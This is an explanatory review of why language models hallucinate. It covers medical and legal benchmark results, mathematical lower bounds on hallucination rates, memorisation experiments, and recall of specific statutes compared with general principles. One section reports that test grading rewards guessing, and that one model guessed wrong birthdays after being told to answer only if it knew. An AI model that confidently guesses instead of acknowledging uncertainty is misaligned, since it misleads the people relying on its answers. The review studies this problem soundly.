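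The low rates are weaker evidence about exact recall than they seem, because many difficult health conversations require a model to recognise an emergency or ask a good question rather than recall a threshold or a dose. The global-context figures come closest to measuring how often models give guidance for the wrong place, but they may also include advice that ignores which treatments are available locally.

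By 2026, OpenAI had added a successor, HealthBench Professional, and was comparing its models directly with doctors. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians reviewed 3,500 responses, comparing these answers with the models', and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the doctors and the older models. They also found that it less often failed to tailor its advice to the local healthcare system. The ratings covered communication and completeness as well as accuracy, so a model could be rated higher despite some factual errors.

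OpenAI also monitors real health conversations automatically, and reports that the share of responses with at least one suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether the share fell from, say, 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

### Questions that contain a false detail

A question to a chatbot may contain an error because a patient misremembers the name of a test or a doctor pastes in a mistake. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short, physician-validated cases that each contained one invented test, sign or disease. The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. One chatbot described the nonexistent Helkand disease as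 a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

The six models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A one-line warning in the prompt cut the average rate from 66% to 44%. This suggests that the models could often have detected the false detail but by default answered as if it were true.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review from May 2026, classifies this experiment as unlike real-world use because the false details are deliberate. The 50% to 82% range certainly doesn't apply to ordinary questions. But subtle inventions seem to mislead models about as often as blatant ones. Allaf and Ozcan asked 20 questions directly about something fictitious and hid a fictitious detail in 25 otherwise realistic ones. The share of answers that could change treatment was 29.0% for the direct questions, 24.8% for those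 with a hidden detail, and 1.8% for the 55 questions without a false detail.

The method itself produces part of the contrast with ordinary questions. The program counted an invented treatment protocol only if the question contained something fictitious, so it couldn't detect one that a model made up in answer to an ordinary question. It also judged answers by their length and by whether they contained any cautious phrases from a fixed list, so it might have counted a long, blunt denial as an elaboration if the denial used none of those phrases.

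Newer and larger models probably resist false details better. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some doubt in 42.2% of its answers to the orthodontic questions with made-up elements, compared with 8.9% for Llama 3.3. Omar's team also tested 20 models in a much larger experiment that put false claims in clinical notes and social media posts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be harder to mislead, with exceptions.

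False details can also reach a model through its sources. Researchers published material about an invented eye condition, bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots then told users they might have it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that the chatbots treated the condition as real even though the information was plainly wrong.

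### High exam scores and exact items

Models that do well on medical questions can still be unreliable on exact details. In *DrugRAG* (2025), GPT-5 answered 92% of a set of pharmacy questions correctly, o3 89%, GPT-4o 81% and Gemini 3 Pro 75%. Several models repeatedly confused Tavist, a brand of the allergy drug clemastine, with Tavist ND, which contains loratadine. Smaller models also failed to recall standard formulas or got different results when they repeated a calculation.

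GPT-4o shows the contrast most clearly. It answered four out of five pharmacy questions correctly, but nearly half of its references that Allaf and Ozcan could check were missing from the databases. The smaller GPT-4o mini correctly recalled about one in thirty diagnostic codes. However, these tasks differ in more than exactness. Nobody seems to have asked the same models equally difficult questions about mechanisms and doses, so medicine has no direct comparison like the one between design principles and building codes.

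The contrast seems to be weaker in models from 2026, at least for common facts. OpenAI reports fewer factual errors in health conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 coded common diagnoses almost as well from memory as with the code books, though it was still clearly weak on rare codes. No published test appears to cover recall of exact codes or doses from memory in models from late 2026. The ICD-10-CM list is public, so anyone could repeat the coding part of the 2024 experiment on these models.

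## Why language models state wrong facts

In the legal and medical tests, models generally recalled prominent Supreme Court decisions and common diagnostic codes better than obscure ones. The reason is partly mathematical. Even if every sentence in the training data were true, a model that learned to predict that text well would still make false statements about facts the text rarely mentions.

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to give useful and truthful answers. The mathematics covers pretraining, and a separate argument, about how developers test models, is about why post-training leaves many of the errors in place.

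### A lower limit on the error rate

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and then add numbers it has never seen together, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. The number of parking spaces a town requires for a restaurant is also largely arbitrary, although neighbouring towns may have similar rules.

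Suppose the training data mentions local parking standards 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are each the only one of a particular standard. If we remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only mention of its standard, so a model trained on the rest would never have seen that standard. By the same reasoning, the next mention somebody writes has about a 20% chance of concerning a standard that is missing from the data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

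Here, a base model is calibrated if it produces each group of equally probable statements about as often as that group occurs in real text. A model that only repeated its training data would be badly calibrated because it would never produce the new statements that make up 20% of real mentions. At least about 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements it hasn't seen. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

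Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − *q*,

*h* ≥ *m* − *c* − 3*r*/*q* − √(6 ln(6/*q*)/*n*)

where

- *h* is the hallucination rate, the share of the model's generated statements that are false
- *m* is the number of singleton facts, those that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*
- *c* is the model's miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1
- *r* is the highest possible ratio of true statements to false ones
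- *n* is the number of training documents
- *q* is the accepted risk that the bound fails.

The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that all of these facts are true, and that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This last assumption is the strongest, and it fails if, for example, towns copy their neighbours' parking rules, because a model can then guess better than chance. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, but its correction terms are larger.

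### What the bound means for parking standards

In the parking example, *m* is 200/1,000, so the bound is 20% before the corrections. With only 1,000 mentions, the last correction term is 19.6 percentage points at 99% confidence (*q* = 0.01), which reduces the bound to almost zero. With a million mentions and the same share of singletons, that term shrinks to 0.6 points.

The term 3*r*/*q* is a bigger obstacle. At 99% confidence, it equals 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. If a parking standard could plausibly take 100 values, one true and 99 false, the term is about 3, and the bound guarantees nothing however much data there is. Reducing the term to one percentage point would require about 30,000 false statements for each true one. The theorem therefore applies better to references, which can be wrong in very many ways, than to short numbers.

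The 20% is a share of mentions, not of standards. If the other 800 mentions concern only 50 standards, then 200 of the 250 standards in the data (80%) are singletons, but *m* is still 20%. The bound does not imply that the model gets those 200 standards wrong, and the model may have memorised them all. The bound uses them only to estimate how many mentions concern standards that the data lacks.

A planning principle that appears thousands of times adds nothing to *m*. The bound for a set of such principles is close to zero, so calibration doesn't force the model to make errors about them. The model may still make some for other reasons.

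### Producing true statements and recognising them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general bound by comparing the task of producing true statements with the task of sorting true statements from false ones. In the sorting task, half the statements are true and come from real text, and half are false and picked at random. A model that is bad at sorting must also be bad at producing true statements.

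To see why, let |*V*| be the number of possible valid statements and |*E*| the number of possible false ones. We can use any language model to sort valid statements from false ones by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejecting the rest. Let *a* be the share of false statements we wrongly accept and *b* the share of valid statements we wrongly reject. Since the mixture is half valid and half false, the overall sorting error *k* is (*a* + *b*)/2.

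Both kinds of mistake correspond to false output:

- Every accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|*E*|. Together, the accepted falsehoods therefore make up at least a share *a* of what the model writes.
- The rejected truths make up a share *b* of real text. A calibrated model therefore spends about a share *b* of its output on statements below the threshold. True statements can fill at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, because there are only |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest is false.

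Adding the two gives

*h* ≥ 2*k* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *d*

where *d* is the difference between the model's output and real text in the share that lies above the threshold. The only assumption about the training text is that it contains no errors. If the model has seen none of the relevant facts, sorting is guesswork, *k* is close to 1/2, and nearly everything the model states about them is false.

Pretraining tends to make *d* small. If a model gave too much probability to all the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

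Kalai and colleagues then return to arbitrary facts, this time with questions, and with training data that may include "I don't know" as an answer. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. With probability at least 99%,

*h* ≥ *m* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *n*)/√*n* − *d*

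where *n* is now the number of training examples, *m* is the share of them that are the only answered example of their question, and *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question.

This version of the bound works better for short numbers, because 99 possible wrong answers lower it by only two percentage points. But it needs far more data. With 1,000 examples, the third term is 2.4, so the bound again guarantees nothing. With 100 million, the term is about 1.5 percentage points, and the 20% in the parking example would give a well-calibrated model a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 16.5%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about *m*, so no proof could raise the bound much.

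The assumption about proportions may not hold in practice. Planners may ask about small towns more often than the training text mentions them, which would raise the error rate.

The sorting argument also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The company's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably, so V3 was simply poor at the task. False or outdated training text causes further errors.

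### Why later training leaves the habit in place

Under either theorem, a model can still avoid hallucination by abstaining. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful program, which answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines everything else. Such programs avoid errors by giving up calibration. Post-training can also reduce calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after post-training.

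Chatbots nevertheless often guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since the correct date is in autumn.

One proposed cause is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it abstains on the rest, it scores 60. If it guesses on them with a one in ten chance of being right each time, it scores 64 on average, and its users get 36 wrong answers. A developer who chooses between these two versions by score will choose the one that guesses.

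Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

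The *Nature* paper also reports an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors for all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

The argument about incentives is convincing up to a point, and it fits the German test in which ChatGPT-5.1 never declined a question, even though declining was always correct. But nobody in these papers trained a model under different grading rules to see whether it guessed less. The experiment only changed how already trained models answered. Some prominent tests, such as Artificial Analysis's index, already subtract points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want more tests to do this and to tell the model how large the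 penalty is.

### Experiments with singleton facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that generate each item in a list based only on the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that gave an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. The models could produce false combinations, such as a film with the wrong director.

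As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the prediction that hallucination increases with the share of singletons, but the rate was only about half that share. The bound allows a rate below the singleton share if miscalibration is large enough, and miscalibration did rise with the share of singletons. Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide and didn't check whether each result satisfied it.

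They then trained four small language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies were singletons.

The theorem also implies that a model can hallucinate less if it is less well calibrated. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of the training data several times, which made the models overconfident about the repeated examples. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The GPT-2 models hallucinated more after the same late repetition, but improved by 8% to 10% when the repetition came early in training. Repetition at both stages helped none of the four models. Since today's chatbots resemble GPT-2 more than T5, these results are weak evidence that repeating training data would reduce their hallucinations.

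The experiments therefore confirm the effect of singletons better than that of miscalibration. All the models were tiny by current standards. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which are the initials and employers of the theorem's two authors.

### How often a fact must appear

The theorems do not explain why a model would get a fact wrong if that fact appears at least twice in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that this applies to references, since even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's website and in several indexes. If models invent references, there must be another cause, perhaps limited storage. The same may be true of court decisions that several websites publish.

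In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how recall depends on repetition in real training data. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. So it was wrong three quarters of the time even when about ten documents, rather than just one, mentioned both the subject and the answer.

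The counts are rough, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question. Rare facts might also be harder for other reasons, so the team trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents were the cause of the model's earlier accuracy.

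Researchers can control exactly how often a fact is repeated by adding biographies of invented people to the training text. Each appearance of a fact during training counts as one exposure. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of information models store from these biographies. Picking one of eight equally likely values takes three bits. The models stored about two bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit per weight after 100 exposures.

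These figures describe how much a model holds when full, so they don't mean that every fact needs 1,000 exposures. How much a model stores also depends on the rest of its training text. When seven eighths of that text was filler, the models stored about 20 times less useful information at 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less at 1,000. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much like the name of a trustworthy website, reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of two.

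Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of 20,000 invented people, each shown between one and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the learning happened between about 10 and 100 exposures. Lu and Zhang also trained a model with a less resource-intensive kind of arithmetic. Its average prediction error was only about 2% worse, but it needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to learn a fact. A developer who watches only the average error could miss a loss of rare facts.

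The number of exposures needed varies from model to model. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models to memorise random strings of 100 ones and zeros. Larger models needed fewer repetitions, and all the models memorised faster with practice. Once trained on one set of strings, the largest model of the simplest type memorised some strings from a new set after seeing them once. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so they may need far fewer exposures than Lu and Zhang's models did.

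*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) used a paper's citation count to estimate how often it appeared in the training data. The tested model mostly made up the bibliographic details of papers with fewer than about 90 citations, and reproduced them almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,248. But frequency isn't the only factor. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with one billion weights through training and found that it learned some facts mentioned at most ten times and forgot some mentioned more than a thousand times.

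### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the correct fact stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that models never stored from facts that they stored but couldn't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about the same fact without the passage. Two kept the original order, giving the subject and asking for the answer, and two gave the answer and asked for the subject.

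By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, the share fell to 11% or 12%.

Models missed rare facts mainly because they failed to recall facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, compared with 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited ones. When models built for reasoning could reason first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

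The method somewhat exaggerates the gap between storing and recalling facts, because a model got credit for storing a fact if it passed either of two completion tests, but credit for recalling it only if it answered all four questions correctly. A long passage may also help a model guess, although the team tried to remove guessable facts.

A smaller hint can be enough to correct an error. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the correct first token of answers they had got wrong. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with multi-token answers, while random or incorrect first tokens didn't help. The method would prove little for many exact figures, because the first token may be the whole answer, as with "21" for a 21-day deadline.

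A model sometimes seems unable to recall a fact when it has only given the answer in the wrong format. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 quiz questions that a model had answered correctly before extra training and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was marked wrong only because it was too wordy or in the wrong form for the automatic grader. Showing the model four worked examples recovered 90% of the original answers.

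Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not hold outside Wikipedia, whose facts are relatively prominent. Many other websites copy even its least-visited pages. A parking standard that appears only in one town's zoning code could be much rarer, and a model may never have stored it. Reasoning helps much less with facts a model hasn't stored. In the same experiment, it recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models apparently lacked.

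## Why specific rules may be recalled worse than general principles

A parking standard that appears in only one town's zoning code is the kind of fact that models learn badly, and the law contains millions of such facts. The argument that models recall provisions worse than principles rests on five premises:

1. Any one provision appears in few documents.
2. Many provisions are near-copies of one another that differ from place to place.
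3. Numbers and labels, such as section numbers, do not follow from anything else a model knows.
4. Legislatures change rules while the old text stays online.
5. A provision must be exact to be useful, whereas a principle survives paraphrase.

Some of these premises are better supported than others. The last one also concerns how people use and grade answers, so it could raise the error rate for provisions even if models recalled them as well as principles.

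### How much law there is

The US Code has about 54,000 sections, but state law is far larger. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, present StateCodes, a collection of 1.8 million statute sections from all 50 states and 2.2 million regulation sections from 45 of them. These counts are only a rough measure of how much law there is. StateCodes has 4,700 statute sections for Illinois and nearly 160,000 for California, a difference that probably reflects how publishers divide the codes more than how much law each state has.

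Models may have seen less local law than its volume suggests, because much of it is hard to collect automatically. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) describes LOCUS, a collection of local ordinances from 9,239 American cities and counties that runs to about seven million pages. Most codes are on commercial websites designed for reading in a browser, and the team had to deal with anti-bot measures and 15-second delays. Developers who collect training text automatically may meet the same obstacles.

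How often a rule appears in the training data affects recall more than the total volume of law does. StateCodes contains about 756 million words, a tiny amount beside the trillions that developers use to train a frontier model. But thousands of web pages may explain a state's rule on tenants' deposits, while its rule on labelling seed potatoes may appear only in the code and a few copies of it.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each appearance of a rare fact moves the model's weights slightly towards it, but later adjustments from more common text can overwrite that change. The model can also often reduce its prediction error by predicting a common, generic continuation instead of the rare true one. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that larger models can recall academic papers that are cited too rarely for smaller models to recall.

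Hariri and Ho tested how well language models answer questions about state unemployment insurance rules. They took the correct answers from a comparison of state laws that lawyers at the US Department of Labor update every year. One question is whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the federal statute. Given no legal text, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 answered 51% to 56% of these yes-or-no questions correctly. The published precision and recall figures imply that the right answer was yes about 42% of the time, so always answering no would have scored about 58%. These older models seem to have learned almost nothing about how the states' rules differ.

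It is less clear that rarity was the reason. Supplying the legal text helped most in less populous states, as one would expect if the models had seen less of their law. Idaho's F1 score rose by 0.30 and California's by only 0.05. But Mississippi, which is not a large state, had the highest score without the text, and F1 also depends on how often the correct answer for a state is yes.

### Near-copies that differ by place

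State unemployment laws are similar because many follow a federal model. Under the federal rule, a business generally counts as an employer if it has an employee in 20 different weeks of the year or pays $1,500 in wages in a quarter. Alabama and Arizona use the same test. In Alaska, any period of employment is enough, and in California, a payroll of more than $100 is enough. A model that has learned the common rule will give equally plausible answers for Alabama and Alaska, but the Alaska answer will be wrong.

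*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on facts that web documents give conflicting accounts of. The more the documents favoured one account, the more often models recalled only that one. Models recalled both accounts more often when the less common one appeared in more documents. This is only an analogy for state law, because different states' rules don't contradict each other and the name of the state could help a model keep them apart.

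With local rules, a model must also work out which body's rule controls. This may depend on state statutes, county ordinances, city codes and the powers the state has given each body. In LOCUS, county codes contain more zoning than city codes, which contain more rules on nuisance and public order. Peskoff and colleagues link this to counties' role in regulating land outside cities. But in the Northeast, towns keep more control over land use, and county codes contain less zoning. A model that applied the pattern from the rest of the country to a northeastern town could give the wrong answer even if it recalled a real county rule accurately.

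LOCUS doesn't establish which rule applies to a particular site. For each county it covers, the public version contains either the county's code or that of its largest city, whichever is longer. A restaurant in a smaller town may be subject to neither. AI models also assigned the topic labels used to compare cities and counties, and the team still hopes to have lawyers and judges evaluate those labels. LOCUS doesn't test chatbots, so it shows how wrong-place errors could arise in local law but not how often they do.

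### Numbers and labels

You can understand why towns require parking without knowing how many spaces a particular town requires or which section of its code sets the number. The results on Chinese building codes fit this, because the models did much better on design principles than on values in tables.

But arbitrary details aren't always hard to recall. The standard French corporate tax rate, in article 219 of the tax code, was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, left this rate out of their scored test because, they explain, frontier models reliably memorise such well-known figures. (Their introduction claims the opposite, that a model asked for the 2018 rate will reliably answer 25%.)

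They chose obscure figures instead, such as allowances and tariffs for particular installations. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gave both the right article and the right figure for the date on an average of 3.0% of 209 questions. The team had already removed every question whose answer a model gave in any of four attempts, so 3.0% isn't the models' accuracy on French tax law as a whole. A model can't deduce a corporate tax rate or an obscure tariff, so if the team is right about the well-known rates, arbitrary facts are a problem mainly when they are also rare.

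### Rules that change

In *NitiBench+*, 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite at least one provision that has since changed or ceased to apply. The share is high partly because some decisions date from the 1930s and one changed provision is enough to count. The problem is much smaller over a shorter period. An earlier test by the same team used Thai statutes as they stood in 2024, and two years later only 2.3% of its citations were out of date.

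Many amendments also leave the answer unchanged. In 2025, Thailand replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in its rule on dividing marital property, but spouses still split the property in half. A similarly small change in wording can affect the outcome. A 1999 amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which ended the protection of some people who had bought property in good faith. Of the 759 test questions on amended law, 331 involved changes of wording only. Giving models the current text instead of the text in force at the time did not lower their scores on those questions, but lowered them by 0.45 points out of 10 on the others.

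Several versions of a rule coexist in the training text, and a model may pick one that is too old or too new. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that old text online is the main cause of wrong-version errors, which would lead models to give mostly old rules. Models can hardly avoid giving an old rule when an amendment postdates their training. In the Chinese Civil Code test, however, most errors came from applying the new code where an earlier statute governed. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning could make this worse, as when Qwen3-30B's score on cases under earlier law fell from 29% to 2% when it reasoned first. In the German test, Prior and colleagues found that models did only slightly better on questions set after October 2014 than on those set earlier, except when the models searched the web.

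Models also have an incomplete memory of when each version of a law applied. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about the history of Chinese statutes. Gemini 3 Flash correctly gave the date a version took effect 88% of the time, but no model correctly named the version in force on a given date more than 61% of the time. Many of the wrong answers differed from the expected one only in a tag attached to the version's name, and GPT-5.4 mostly left the tag out. Some of these errors may come from strict grading.

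Laws that amend other laws often state only what to insert or delete, so a model that has read the original statute and the amendment may never have seen the combined text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which models applied amendment instructions to statutes. The resulting text was exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

### An example: shops in England and Wales

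In British planning law, the correct rule can depend on both place and date. The Town and Country Planning (Use Classes) Order 1987 groups buildings by use in both England and Wales. A change of use within a class needs no planning permission, while a change to another class often does. The order put most shops in class A1 and cafés in class A3. On 1 September 2020, amending regulations moved most shops and cafés in England into a new class E, but Wales kept A1 and A3. Turning a shop into a café therefore generally needs planning permission in Cardiff but usually doesn't in Bristol.

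| Shop | Correct class | Possible wrong answer | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol, today | E | A1 | Wrong version or wrong place |
| Bristol, in 2018 | A1 | E | Wrong version |
| Cardiff, today | A1 | E | Wrong place |

A model could make any of these errors without inventing anything. English planning decisions, leases and council guidance referred to class A1 for 33 years, and many are still online. Newer English pages may explain that class E has replaced A1 without mentioning Wales. Both "A1" and "E" are plausible continuations of "The shop is in use class", so the model has to use the place and date to choose between them.

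If the model answers A1 for the shop in Bristol today, it may have recalled either England's old rule or the current Welsh one, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Citing the 1987 order doesn't show which either, because the order has the same name in both countries.

Planning law controls changes of use but lets people switch freely between sufficiently similar uses. This general principle was true in both countries before and after 2020, and it stays true in almost any wording. The example illustrates the mechanism and isn't a test result. Current models may well get all three shops right, because English planners have written a great deal about class E.

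### Teaching a model an amended rule

In an early experiment reported in *LeKUBE*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models new law by further training. Annotators from law schools wrote 180 fictional amendments to China's criminal law and Civil Code, and the team trained four small, now obsolete models to recite the amended articles. Three then recited between 77% and 94% of the articles word for word. The training ruined the fourth, ChatLaw, which recited almost none.

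The three successful models gained little else. ChatGLM3 recited 93% of the new articles but correctly identified an article from its text only 7% of the time, compared with 9% before the training. On multiple-choice cases whose answers depended on the amendments, the three models' accuracy changed by less than three percentage points. A model can therefore memorise a provision without being able to give its number or apply it. The models were always trained to produce an article's text from its number, which probably explains why they couldn't do the reverse.

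Models can also rely on what they learned in training instead of new text in the prompt. *BLT* (2023) describes a test in which researchers slightly altered sections of the US Code, put them in the prompt and asked for a particular subsection. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording in only 17 of 1,000 cases. *CALRK-Bench* (2026) cites a 2025 study, LawShift, which found that models often failed to adjust their judgments properly after a statute changed.

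### Evidence against the hypothesis

Several results don't fit a simple contrast between principles and provisions. The planning exams show little or no gap between the two. In the Japanese bar answers, models got statutes right far more often than precedents. Claude Opus 5 could recite often-cited German provisions almost word for word. Models can evidently learn exact text when it appears often enough in their training data.

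The best current models also know a good deal of Thai law. In *NitiBench+*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 on the Thai bar exam's grading scale when answering from memory. The five leading models scored between 7.58 and 8.04 when given the statute sections the court had relied on, so gaps in its knowledge of the statutes lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score only a little. However, the questions come from published decisions, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Open-weight models scored only 0.95 to 3.92 from memory.

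Even the leading models cited sections less reliably than their overall scores suggest. No model had an F1 above 0.60 when matching the court's sections from memory, whereas the proprietary models reached 0.86 to 0.92 when given the sections. This fits the hypothesis, because a model can reason well about a case without remembering exactly which sections apply. But F1 also falls when a model cites a relevant section that the court didn't use, so the measure overstates the gap in memory.

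### Difficulty, grading and repetition

Most comparisons between principles and provisions don't control for how hard the questions are. A question about a famous tax rate can be easier than one about an obscure theory of urban growth. The French test is an extreme case because it was deliberately limited to questions that models couldn't answer. Scores from human professionals on the same questions would help to distinguish questions that are hard in general from those about facts that models in particular recall badly.

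Stricter grading can lower a model's scores on specific rules relative to general principles, even when it recalls each detail equally well. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of recalling any one detail. A question about a principle may require only one detail, the general idea, so the model scores 90%. If a question about a provision requires the right figure, section and version, and errors are independent, the model scores 0.9³, or 73%. The 17-point gap matters to a lawyer who needs all three details, but it doesn't show that the model recalls any of them less well.

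Repetition is harder to separate from the hypothesis because it is part of the explanation. Textbooks repeat principles, while most provisions appear in few places. If repetition explains the whole gap, a model should recall a provision as well as a principle whether both are famous or both are obscure. Lawyers would then have more reason to worry about how obscure a rule is than how specific it is.

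### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Tests on commercial models can't settle why specific rules may be recalled worse than general principles, because outsiders don't know how often each fact appeared in training. *Predictable Confabulations* similarly says that a direct test requires researchers to control the training data and vary a concept's frequency independently of model size.

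Researchers could use invented towns to compare how well a model recalls general policies and specific rules. They would write planning documents for each town, mix them into ordinary text and train a model from scratch on the mixture. Each town would have one general policy and one specific rule. The policy might base parking requirements on floor area, seats, staff or one of five other measures. The rule might require between one and eight spaces for a small café. Each fact would have eight equally likely values, and the test questions would offer all eight, so a guess would be right one time in eight for both. Both facts would appear equally often, say once, 10 times or 100 times, and in equally varied wording.

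If the model still recalled the rules worse than the policies, the likely cause would be the rules' specific form. If it recalled both equally well, the gaps in real tests would have to come from something the experiment had held constant or left out. The researchers could then add one complication at a time: neighbouring towns with different figures, an amended code alongside the old one, or questions that require the exact number with no answer options.

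Unlike a real principle, an arbitrary policy is not supported by other knowledge. A further version of the experiment should therefore include documents that explain why each town chose its policy. If recall improved for the policies but not for the rules, that would support the premise about numbers and labels.

The experiment would need many towns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap when accuracy is near 50%, researchers would need about 1,600 questions of each kind at each level of repetition. By comparison, China's planning exam has 100 questions per subject. Researchers could run a cheaper version on an existing model with published training data, matching real principles with provisions that are mentioned in a similar number of documents and that professionals answer questions about equally well. This version would be less conclusive, because a document can mention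 a rule without stating it correctly.

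## Whether a model can tell when it does not know

Uneven recall would do much less harm if a model were less confident when its recall was poor. Suppose a model recalls the parking standards of some towns but not others. A planner could rely on its confident answers and look up the rest. But if the model gives made-up standards just as confidently, the planner has to check everything.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about parking standards. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, and 57 of them are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 are right. This model is perfectly calibrated, and a planner who looks up only the 40 less confident answers will catch 16 of the 19 errors.

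To be useful, a model's confidence must be not only calibrated but also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A second model might also get 81 of the 100 answers right and state 81% confidence every time. It is just as well calibrated, but the planner would have to look up all 100 answers to find the errors.

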